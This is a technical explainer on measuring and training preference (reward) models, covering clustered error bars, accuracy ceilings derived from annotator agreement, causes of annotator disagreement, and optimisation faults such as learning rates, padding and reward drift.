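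The 1,000 held-out prompts are a sample of all the prompts the developer could have used, and a different sample would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error measures how much accuracy typically varies between samples. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured accuracy, and would contain the true accuracy for about 95% of samples.

If the 6,000 pairs were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 6000}$, or 0.58 points, and the interval would be ±1.1 points. But some prompts are harder than others, and pairs from the same prompt share responses. If the model overrates response D, it may get A, B and C against D all wrong. With $k$ pairs per prompt and an average correlation of $\rho$ between the results on pairs from the same prompt, the standard error is

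$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)}.$$

With six pairs per prompt and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the last factor is 2.5. The 6,000 pairs then provide only as much information as 2,400 independent pairs, and the interval widens to ±1.8 points.

| Correlation within a prompt | Equivalent number of independent pairs | 95% interval at 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | ±1.1 points |
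| 0.1 | 4,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.3 | 2,400 | ±1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 1,714 | ±2.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | ±2.8 points |

The correlation is unlikely to be zero. Even if a model puts four responses in random order, its six pairwise results have an average correlation of about 0.09 because they all come from one order. Differences in difficulty between prompts raise the correlation further.

The developer doesn't have to assume a value. When every prompt has the same number of pairs, they can compute the accuracy for each prompt, take the standard deviation of these 1,000 figures and divide by $\sqrt{1000}$. A standard deviation of 29 points would give the ±1.8 above. For unequal numbers of pairs, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula for clustered standard errors, which multiplies the deviations of every two results in the same group and adds up the products. The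 developer can also draw 1,000 prompts at random with replacement, keep all the pairs from each, recompute the accuracy and repeat this many times. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way.

The correction can be large in real data. Miller found that correcting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correction increased the standard error by 88% on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, but by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. In the running example, ignoring the correlation would make the standard error 37% too small.

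The developer can narrow the interval to ±1 point by increasing the number of held-out prompts to about 3,200. Ranking more responses per prompt helps much less, because at a correlation of 0.3 the interval on 1,000 prompts can't fall below ±1.5 points, however many pairs each prompt has. These intervals don't account for mistakes in the test labels, which can shift the measured accuracy.

### When a change counts as progress

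Suppose the developer trains for longer and accuracy rises from 72% to 73%. If they measured the two checkpoints on different sets of 1,000 prompts, the combined uncertainty in the difference would be about ±2.5 points, so a 1-point rise would be weak evidence of progress.

Testing both checkpoints on the same pairs narrows the interval. Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same pairs right, and those pairs cancel out when the developer subtracts one result from the other. Only the pairs whose result changed add uncertainty. Suppose the later checkpoint corrects 360 of the earlier one's mistakes and makes 300 new ones. The gain is 60 pairs, or 1 point. If the changes also have a correlation of 0.3 within each prompt, the standard error of the difference is approximately

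$$\frac{\sqrt{(360 + 300) \times 2.5}}{6000} = 0.0068,$$

and the interval is ±1.3 points. The true change could be anywhere from −0.3 to +2.3 points, so this rise doesn't yet count as progress. A developer who treated the pairs as independent would get ±0.8 and conclude that the model had improved.

For these two checkpoints, accuracy has to rise by more than about 1.3 points for the gain to be distinguishable from noise. The threshold is higher for models that have less in common and lower when fewer results change. If only 200 pairs had changed, it would be about 0.7 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is about the same as that of one model's score. By that rule, two separately trained preference models would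 need to differ by about 1.8 points here.

A smooth training curve can make held-out accuracy look more precise than it is. Wang points out that every point on the curve comes from the same test prompts, so its ups and downs reflect changes in the model but not the luck involved in choosing those prompts. Held-out accuracy could stay between 71.8% and 72.2% for thousands of updates and still be nearly 2 points away from the accuracy on all prompts.

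When accuracy varies between checkpoints, averaging over several of them can make it easier to detect a difference between training runs. Wang compared two runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. With single checkpoints, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. A preference model would probably gain less, because it gives the same response the same reward every time, while a language model writing code produces a different answer on each attempt.

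Comparing many results at once calls for a stricter threshold. If the developer checks 20 subject areas separately and nothing has changed, about one of them will show a difference outside its 95% interval. The intervals are also much wider. With 50 prompts per area and the same assumed correlation, an accuracy of 72% has an interval of about ±8 points. *evalci* corrects for the number of comparisons by adjusting all the results together, including those the developer doesn't plan to report.

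## Estimating the highest accuracy the labels allow

Held-out accuracy measures how often the model agrees with the annotator who labelled each pair. If annotators disagree about a pair, even a model that always picks the response most of them prefer will sometimes disagree with the label. The accuracy ceiling is the highest expected accuracy any model could reach against such labels. In the running example, the developer needs to know whether the ceiling is near 73%, which would leave almost no room for improvement, or near 84%.

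### From agreement to a ceiling

For one pair, let $q$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first response. A model that picks the first response matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability $q$, and a model that picks the second matches with probability $1-q$. The best choice is the majority's, so the ceiling is

$$C = \mathbb{E}[\max(q,\,1-q)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. Most datasets have one label per pair, which says nothing about $q$. What developers can measure fairly cheaply is agreement, by having two annotators label the same pairs. Both choose the first response with probability $q^2$ and both choose the second with probability $(1-q)^2$, so the agreement rate is

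$$p = \mathbb{E}[q^2 + (1-q)^2].$$

To connect the two, let $d = |2q-1|$ measure how far the annotators lean to one side, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. Then $\max(q,1-q) = (1+d)/2$ and $q^2+(1-q)^2 = (1+d^2)/2$, which gives

$$C = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d]}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}.$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, so $C$ is at least $p$. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is at most $\sqrt{2p-1}$. Together,

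$$p \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2p-1}}{2}.$$

This is a derivation from the definitions, not an experimental finding. At 73% agreement, it puts the ceiling anywhere from 73% to 83.9%.

The lower bound applies when annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. At 73% agreement, they would be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on 54%. The best model would get all of the first group right and half of the second, for an accuracy of 73%. The upper bound applies when every pair is equally noisy, with 83.9% of annotators on one side, so the best model would reach 83.9%. A model at 72% could gain about 1 point in the first case and about 12 in the second.

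### Why a model can beat a single annotator

A model at the accuracy ceiling usually agrees with annotators more often than they agree with one another. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of annotators prefer the same response. Two random annotators then agree only 68% of the time, because each sometimes departs from the majority. A model that always chooses the majority's response agrees with a random annotator 80% of the time.

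Even with one label per pair, a model can learn which response most annotators prefer, because individual disagreements with the majority partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. Shen and colleagues found that preference models tolerate a good deal of label noise. A model's accuracy can therefore exceed the agreement between annotators. Inoshita (2026) reports in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* that Richie and colleagues showed this by simulation.

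### What the bounds assume

The derivation assumes that annotators are exchangeable and independent, meaning that each label comes from a random member of the same group who doesn't know what the others chose.

Discussion between annotators breaks this assumption. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project that trained preference models on comparisons of summaries. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Putting 95% into the formula would give a ceiling far too high for labels from people working alone.

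The ceiling calculated for a random annotator also holds only if the model can't infer anything about who judged a pair. PRISM participants rated responses to prompts they had written themselves, so a prompt may reveal something about the judge's taste. A model that used this information could exceed the ceiling.

The developer also has to measure agreement and accuracy on the same kind of pairs. If the developer measures agreement only on best-against-worst pairs, or drops pairs that either annotator called a tie, the estimated ceiling will be too high for a test set that includes every pair. In the summarisation project, agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

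### Why a fourth label helps and a third doesn't

A third label per pair makes the estimate of $p$ more precise, but it adds no information about where the ceiling lies between the bounds. Three annotators all agree on a pair with probability $q^3+(1-q)^3$, which equals $1-3q(1-q)$, and two annotators agree with probability $1-2q(1-q)$. The average rate of three-way agreement is therefore $(3p-1)/2$, whatever the mix of easy and disputed pairs.

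With four labels, the developer can count even splits. A pair splits 2–2 with probability

$$6q^2(1-q)^2 = \tfrac{3}{8}(1-d^2)^2,$$

and this contains $d^4$, whose average $p$ doesn't determine. The two extreme cases at 73% agreement now look different:

| | All pairs equally noisy | Every pair unanimous or a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels agree | 73% | 73% |
| Three labels agree | 59.5% | 59.5% |
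| Four labels split 2–2 | 11% | 20% |
| Accuracy ceiling | 83.9% | 73% |

An intermediate rate of 2–2 splits narrows the range considerably. If 15% of pairs split 2–2, the ceiling must lie between 77.6% and 82.1%. It is lowest when 34% of pairs are coin flips and 92% of annotators agree on each of the remaining pairs. It is highest when annotators are unanimous on 27% of pairs and 75% of them agree on each of the rest.

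The developer in the running example already has one ranking for each held-out prompt. Buying 600 more, three for each of 200 prompts, would bring those prompts to four rankings each and give 1,200 pairs. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the sampling error on a 15% rate would be about ±3 points, small enough to tell 11% from 20%.

The ceiling estimated in *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning with language models, depends heavily on one assumption. Human annotators chose among three options, and any two agreed 71.7% of the time. Assuming that every item is equally noisy, the paper calculates a ceiling of 83.9% (it matches the figure above by coincidence). As a check, it calculates how often three annotators should all agree, and the result is close to the observed rate of 59.0%. But both agreement rates also fit a very different mix, in which annotators are unanimous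 on 47.8% of items, evenly split between two options on 39.0%, and evenly split among all three on 13.2%. The ceiling would then be 71.7%.

### Measured agreement and accuracy

The table compares agreement with model accuracy for InstructGPT and the summarisation project. The accuracy ceilings are calculated from the agreement rates. The summarisation rows are for a 6.7-billion-parameter preference model trained on summaries of Reddit posts.

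| Pairs | Two annotators agree | Possible ceiling | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT responses | 72.6% | 72.6% to 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Reddit summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model | 68.6% | 68.6% to 80.5% | 70.8% |
| Reddit summaries by a 6.7-billion-parameter model | 70.8% | 70.8% to 82.2% | 69.7% |
| News summaries | 66.9% | 66.9% to 79.1% | 66.5% |

In every row, the model agrees with annotators about as often as they agree with one another. On the first set of Reddit summaries, its agreement rate was 2.2 points higher, which is within the margin of error. The highest accuracy the labels allow could still be roughly 10 to 13 points above the models' accuracy, so matching the annotators' agreement rate doesn't show that the models had learned all they could from the labels.

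Several labelers in the summarisation project judged the same pairs, which gives some evidence of where in the range the ceiling lies. The majority vote of three labelers would predict a fourth no better than a single labeler does if every pair were either unanimous or a coin flip, but clearly better if all pairs were equally noisy. On the first set of Reddit summaries, a labeler agreed with the majority of at least three others 74.4% of the time, up from 68.6% with a single labeler. Equal noise would also give 74.4% with exactly three others. On the second set, agreement rose from 70.8% to 73.1%, whereas equal noise would have given 76.9%. The standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so this is weak evidence that the ceiling is above the lower bound. Predictions based on other labelers' votes can't beat the ceiling either, so the ceiling on the first set is probably above 74%, which left the preference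 model room to improve.

Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. For InstructGPT, a second group of labelers, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This would allow a ceiling of up to 86.9%. (The preference models' 69.6% accuracy on new labelers comes from a different test, in which OpenAI left out one fifth of the original labelers at a time.)

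Published agreement figures measure different things. In the summarisation project's training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. They agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one subset, and Shen and colleagues give 76% for the project's agreement with the collected preferences. The rate between labelers belongs in the formula because labelers supply the test labels. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

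### Ceilings from small panels

When each pair has several labels, the majority's average share of the labels can be used instead of the bounds. With few annotators, this estimate is too high because some majorities arise by chance.

For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten professional designers to judge images from four text-to-image models. Two groups of five worked through nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. Every designer compared all six pairs of images for a prompt, so each pair has five votes. *TASTE* reports two ceilings on accuracy. The first, the "single-rater ceiling", is the average share of votes on the majority side, 0.741. The second, 0.767, is the expected accuracy of a model that is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and guesses on 3–2 pairs.

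A simple test of both estimators is to apply them to votes that five people cast at random, since no model could then do better than 50%.

| | Random votes | TASTE designers |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 pairs | 6.25% | 17.3% |
| 4–1 pairs | 31.25% | 36.1% |
| 3–2 pairs | 62.5% | 46.6% |
| First ceiling | 68.75% | 74.1% |
| Second ceiling | 68.75% | 76.7% |

Both estimators give 68.75% for random votes, so most of the difference between 50% and 74.1% comes from the method. The paper's table of reference values lists 0.625 as the average majority share for random voting, but that is the proportion of pairs that split 3–2. The distribution in its appendix implies an average of 0.6875.

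Zhu and colleagues describe the first ceiling as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but their formula mistakenly includes the rater's own vote in that majority. On a 3–2 pair, leaving out one of the three majority voters produces a 2–2 tie, which earns half credit. Leaving out one of the two minority voters produces a 3–1 majority against that voter, which earns no credit. The average score on such a pair is therefore 0.3, but the formula gives 0.6. With this correction, random voters score 50%, as they should, and the designers score 60.2%.

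Zhu and colleagues' best model matched the panel's majority on 61.1% of pairs, which they place 13 points below a single designer. By the corrected figure, the model does about as well as a single designer. The comparison is loose because the model's score comes from a validation subset and uses all five votes. The model also takes both images as input together. The best version that scored each image separately, as a standard preference model does, reached 58.3%.

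The vote splits imply that two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs, so the formula puts the accuracy ceiling against one designer's choice between 57.6% and 69.5%. Using all five votes narrows this to roughly 63% to 69%. The majority of five is a steadier label than a single vote, and the same calculation puts the ceiling against it at roughly 70% to 81%. The model's 61.1% is well below that range, so there is still room for improvement. Because the ceiling is higher against majority votes, a developer who switches the test labels from single votes to majority votes can see accuracy rise without any change in the model.

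Larger panels reduce the error but don't remove it. If fifteen people voted at random, the average majority share would be 60%. Keeping only the pairs where at least 11 of the 15 happened to agree would raise it to 76%. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports a ceiling of this kind for synthetic speech. Individual listeners agreed with clear majorities 88.7% of the time on one dataset and 76.4% on another, which had fifteen listeners per pair. The paper also splits the listeners into random halves, whose majorities agreed on 81% of pairs in the first dataset but only 53% in the second, barely above chance. The 76.4% is therefore poor evidence that a model could come close to that accuracy on all the pairs.

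Inoshita addresses the same problem for emotion labels on text, where each item has an average of 3.4 annotators. The method divides each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one and tests the model on the other, so that chance patterns in the same votes can't inflate both the ceiling and the model's score. Inoshita also reports a range from several estimators. With seven emotion categories, treating the observed vote shares as the true ones gave a minimum error of 25.8%, while a Bayesian estimator designed for small samples gave 39.1%. The ceiling could therefore be from about 61% to 74%, and the same classifier could look close to it or far from it depending on the estimator. The only claim that held up under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

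For preference pairs, small panels make agreement and the rate of 2–2 splits less precise but don't bias them, which is an advantage over the average majority share. A range based on these two measures is wide, but majorities that arise by chance don't inflate it.

### Why annotators disagree

If most disagreement came from carelessness, better annotators could raise the ceiling. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two datasets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The paper counted a pair as disputed when annotators preferred different responses, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed.

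They then read samples of disputed pairs and classified the causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
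| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Answer against refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. Classifying disagreements involves judgement, and the three researchers who checked the classification agreed only moderately (a Cohen's κ of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the conclusion is plausible. If one annotator wants a 50-word answer about a necklace and another wants 350 words, reading more carefully won't make them agree. A clearer prompt or instructions about the intended reader might, because annotators would then be answering the same question.

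Removing disputed pairs from the data also raises the ceiling, because it makes the test easier. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, so a test set drawn from it has a higher ceiling than one drawn from the full set of annotations.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether preference models' predictions reflect disagreement among annotators. An ideal Bradley-Terry model would give the preferred response a probability near 50% when annotators are evenly split and near 100% when they all agree. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset, using either the majority label or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. Even when training included every label, the models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

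The researchers then tested whether a small reward margin identifies pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured the chance that a disputed pair has a smaller margin than an agreed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, though their pairwise accuracy was 65% to 68%. A developer therefore can't assume that the pairs with small margins are the ones limiting accuracy.

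A model that predicts an average reward and a spread for each response was better at recognising disputed pairs, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The spread lets it represent a response that some people like and others don't. Its pairwise accuracy was 66% and 68%, almost the same as that of the best Bradley-Terry models. It had learned more about the annotators, but pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how well a model recognises disputed pairs.

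## Optimisation faults that stall or destabilise training

If the labels would allow 80% pairwise accuracy and the model stays at 72%, the training procedure may be at fault. Each update changes the parameters based on the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each parameter. Updates can be too large, too small or dominated by the wrong pairs, and any of these can keep accuracy below what the labels allow.

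### What sets the size of an update

For one pair with reward margin $m$, the Bradley-Terry loss is $-\ln\sigma(m)$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -(1-\sigma(m)) = -\sigma(-m).$$

The quantity $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, or the prediction error. It is near 1 for a badly misranked pair and near 0 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a wide margin. At the output layer, $m = w\cdot(h^+ - h^-)$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient for $w$ and its length are therefore

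$$\nabla_w L = -\sigma(-m)\,(h^+ - h^-), \qquad \lVert\nabla_w L\rVert = \sigma(-m)\,\lVert h^+ - h^-\rVert.$$

The second factor is the representation distance, which measures how differently the network encodes the two responses. It can outweigh the prediction error, as in these two invented pairs:

| | Misranked by 1 | Correctly ranked by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Representation distance | 1 | 10 |
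| Size of the update to $w$ | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| Resulting change in the pair's own margin | 0.73 | 11.9 |

The last two rows assume plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. The pair already in the right order gets the larger update. The last row is more lopsided because the change in a pair's margin grows with the square of the distance.

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) extend this analysis to the rest of the network. Under a smoothness assumption, they show that the length of the whole gradient is at most a constant times the prediction error times the distance. This is only an upper limit, so they also measured how closely distance tracks the gradient of the margin. The correlation was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later.

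They then grouped pairs by margin, so that every pair in a group had nearly the same prediction error. Within each group, gradients still grew with distance. On the RewardBench benchmark, pairs in the Reasoning category had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients on average. In many of these pairs, the two responses are almost identical. One pair has two functions that convert grade averages to letters, and the only difference is that the wrong one returns "E+" instead of "E" for the lowest grade. Safety pairs often contrast a refusal with an answer, so their distances are much larger.

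### Reweighting pairs by distance

To reduce the effect of distance, Xie and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a weight. Their method, NormBT, uses

$$\tilde w = \frac{\mu_t}{\lVert h^+ - h^-\rVert + \epsilon}, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = 0.9\,\mu_t + 0.1\,\hat\mu_t,$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ is the average distance in the current batch, $\mu_t$ is a running average over earlier batches and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats the weight as fixed, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the distance in the weight. With a running average of 5, the pairs in the table would get weights of 5 and 0.5, and updates of 3.66 and 0.60. The misranked pair now counts about six times as much as the other.

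The running average matters because distances change as the network learns. Without it, gemma-2b-it averaged 67.8% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% with the ordinary loss and 73.6% with full NormBT.

Xie and colleagues trained both models for one epoch on each of two datasets of 80,000 pairs, Unified-Feedback and Skywork-Reward-Preference. They tuned the learning rate for the ordinary loss, so a poorly chosen rate probably doesn't explain NormBT's gains. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when NormBT replaces the ordinary loss.

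| Model and data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +2.3 |
| gemma, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

(The paper's own average for the second row implies a gain of 1.7, but its baseline figure doesn't match the four category scores.)

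Most of the improvement is in Reasoning, as the analysis predicts. Elsewhere the changes are small or inconsistent, and Llama got worse in two categories when trained on the Skywork data. For Chat-Hard, the choice of data mattered far more than the loss. Gemma scored 40% after training on Unified-Feedback and 73% after training on Skywork, whichever loss it used.

In a repeat on 40,000 pairs with five random seeds per method, the Reasoning gain was 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. This agrees with the main results, but it is fairly weak evidence because there were so few runs. Gains on three harder benchmarks ranged from 0.5 to 4.1 points. Best-of-N selection with NormBT also gave better responses, as judged by a larger preference model.

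Simpler changes recovered some of NormBT's benefit. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any batch gradient above a set length, raised gemma's Reasoning score by 2.6 points, about half of NormBT's gain. All these runs used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Xie and colleagues report no runs with the more common AdamW optimiser, which rescales each parameter's update by its recent gradients. AdamW doesn't rebalance the pairs within a batch, so NormBT could still help, but the gain may differ.

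NormBT can also give too much weight to trivial differences in ranked data. A pair at one hundredth of the average distance gets a weight of about 100, whether the responses differ by a decisive bug or a trivial change of wording. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with equal ratings and warn that noisy or near-duplicate pairs need care. In the running example, pairs of adjacent responses in a ranking are likely to include such cases, and adjacent pairs also have the least reliable labels. NormBT is therefore most worth trying if accuracy is low on code or maths pairs whose correct order is certain.

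### Faults in the settings

Published settings differ by more than a factor of ten, so copying a default is a common way to get the learning rate wrong.

| Setup | Model size | Highest learning rate | Pairs per update | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 6 billion | 0.000009 | up to 2,304 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | 13 billion | 0.000002 | up to 160 | 4 |
| TRL defaults | any | 0.0001 | 8 per processor | 3 |

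TRL's default learning rate is 50 times the rate that Li and colleagues used. The library's introductory example trains a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and higher rates usually work for small models. For a model with several billion parameters, a search centred on 0.00001 is safer, especially since large models can be unstable, as OpenAI found at 175 billion parameters. Hugging Face suggests a rate of about 0.001 for training only adapters, which are small matrices added to the model.

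The main faults leave different traces in the training logs:

| Fault | Loss | Accuracy | Gradient norm | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | spikes, or returns to 0.693 | erratic, or near 50% | spikes | margins swing widely |
| Learning rate too low | still falling at the end | still rising slowly | steady | margins stay small |
| Batches too small | jagged | varies between checkpoints | varies widely | little change on average |
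| Output layer starts too large | starts far above 0.693 | starts near 50% | large at first | wide margins from the first update |
| Score read at padding | noisy | changes with batch size | erratic | same response gets different scores |
| Reward scale drifts | held-out loss rises | flat | may rise or fall | average or margins keep growing |

**Learning rate.** A rate that is too high can damage what the language model learned before preference training, and later updates may not repair it. TRL clips gradients to a maximum norm of 1 by default and logs the norm before clipping, so spikes remain visible. A rate that is too low is easier to miss because the schedule can make training look finished. TRL lowers the rate linearly to zero, so the last 10% of updates account for only 1% of the learning rate summed over the run. Accuracy would flatten at the end even if the model could still improve.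 The plateau in the running example starts early, so this explanation is less likely there.

**Batch size.** If pairs are independent, a gradient computed from 8 pairs has about 5.7 times the random error of one computed from 256. Grouping pairs by prompt makes small batches less varied still, since 8 pairs can come from only two prompts. A developer short of memory can add up gradients from several small batches before each update. Very large batches reduce the number of updates per epoch. With 64 prompts per batch, the 9,000 training prompts in the running example give only 141 updates, which may be too few at a low learning rate.

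**Output layer.** *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice of starting with random weights that have a variance of $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the length of the hidden state. This gives $w$ a length of about 1. If $H$ is 3,072 and the hidden states of the two responses are 10 apart, a typical starting margin is about 0.18 and the loss is close to 0.693. With a variance of 1, typical margins would be about 10 and the average loss about 4, so the first updates would mostly undo random mistakes.

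When training with adapters, Hugging Face recommends explicitly listing the output layer among the parts to train and save. If a developer forgets, the layer keeps its random weights during training. Loading the adapters later may also create a new random layer, and accuracy then drops to about 50% even though the training log showed no problem.

**Padding.** Software fills shorter responses with padding tokens so that every sequence in a batch has the same length. The reward should come from the last real token. If the code reads the last position, a short response's reward comes from padding and can depend on the longest response in the batch. Scoring a response alone and then beside a much longer one tests for this, since the two rewards should match apart from small rounding differences. TRL uses the end-of-text token as padding when a tokenizer has no padding token. Code that then treats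 every end-of-text token as padding will read the reward one token too early.

### Keeping rewards in a usable range

The overall level of the rewards can drift because adding the same amount to both rewards in a pair does not change the loss. The margins can also keep growing, because once a model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards always lowers the training loss. Hong and colleagues found that the length of $w$ stayed close to 1 during training while the distance between hidden states grew steadily, so the wider margins came mainly from changes in the hidden states.

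Wide margins increase the loss on held-out pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. Suppose accuracy is 72% and every margin has the same size. The average held-out loss is lowest, at 0.593, when that size is 0.94. When the size is 3, the loss is 0.889, which is worse than the 0.693 of an untrained model. Held-out loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays flat solely because the margins have grown.

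Developers can change the loss in several ways to control margins or scale. Here $g$ is the gap between two responses' ratings, and $c$ and $m_0$ are constants the developer chooses.

| Method | Loss or added term for a pair | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Margin inside | $-\ln\sigma(m-g)$ | asks for wider margins on wider rating gaps |
| Margin outside | $-g\ln\sigma(m)$ | gives wider rating gaps more weight |
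| Centring | add $c\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$ | pulls the midpoint of the two rewards towards 0 |
| Size penalty | add $c\,\big((r^+)^2 + (r^-)^2\big)$ | limits both level and margin |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,m_0 - m)$ | stops pushing once the margin reaches $m_0$ |
| Normalised margin | $-\ln\sigma\big(m/\sqrt{(r^+)^2+(r^-)^2}\big)$ | removes the benefit of scaling up both rewards |

Xie and colleagues found little benefit from rating margins. On Gemma with Unified-Feedback, the inside version lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point and the outside version raised it by 0.3. They suspect that noisy ratings are part of the reason.

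Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the centring formula with an example coefficient of 0.01 and leaves the penalty off by default. EasyDeL's *reward config*, the settings page of another training library, has it on at 0.1. The difference matters with ranked data. For a single pair, rewards of 3 and −3 incur no penalty, so centring controls only the level. But a response in a ranking belongs to several pairs, and their midpoints can't all be zero unless every reward is. Over all the pairs from $K$ responses, the sum is

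$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i+r_j)^2 = (K-2)\sum_i r_i^2 + \Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2.$$

The first term penalises rewards far from zero, and the penalty grows with the number of responses. Suppose four responses have rewards of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The average Bradley-Terry loss is 0.07. Centring adds 0.07 at a coefficient of 0.01, and 0.67 at a coefficient of 0.1. The larger coefficient would shrink the rewards considerably, though this wouldn't necessarily change their order.

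Hong and colleagues propose penalising the square of the average reward in a batch. They say this restrains extreme rewards, but the formula they print doesn't do so directly, because rewards of +100 and −100 cancel. The formula's gradient is the same for every response in the batch, whereas the gradient they print grows with each response's own reward, as it would if each reward were penalised for its size. They report less variation in the lengths of hidden states and a gain of more than 5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle comparisons, with an 8-billion-parameter model. Xie and colleagues tried the method on Gemma and found no gain on RewardBench (72.2% with and without it).

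Li and colleagues limited rewards to between −10 and 10 during training. This prevents extreme values, but a reward outside the range has no gradient. If both responses in a pair score above 10, both rewards are set to 10, so the loss is 0.693 and the pair doesn't contribute to training. Li and colleagues' model was too accurate for this to have affected most pairs, but they didn't test the effect of the limit separately. A developer who limits rewards should also centre them and check that the logged maximum doesn't stay at the limit.

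### When the model reasons before it judges

Some newer preference models write out their reasoning about a response before scoring it. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for agreeing with the annotator and 0 otherwise. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that this reward weights every pair equally, so the model overfits pairs it already ranks well and neglects the rest.

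Their method, BTPO, has the model write several pieces of reasoning about each response and then answer a question such as "Is this response good?". The score is the average probability of "Yes", $p^+$ for the preferred response and $p^-$ for the rejected one. These play the part of strengths in the Bradley-Terry model, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\big(\nabla\ln p^+ - \nabla\ln p^-\big).$$

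The fraction is again the prediction error. If the preferred response scores 0.9 and the rejected one 0.1, the pair gets a weight of 0.1. If they score 0.3 and 0.6, the model has ranked them in the wrong order and the pair gets a weight of 0.67. The rest of the gradient changes both the final answer and the reasoning, making reasoning that led to "Yes" more likely for preferred responses and less likely for rejected ones.

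Feng and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using four pieces of reasoning per response. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Training method | Helpful and harmless | Following instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with reasoning written beforehand | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| Reward of 1 or 0, both responses shown together | 63.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
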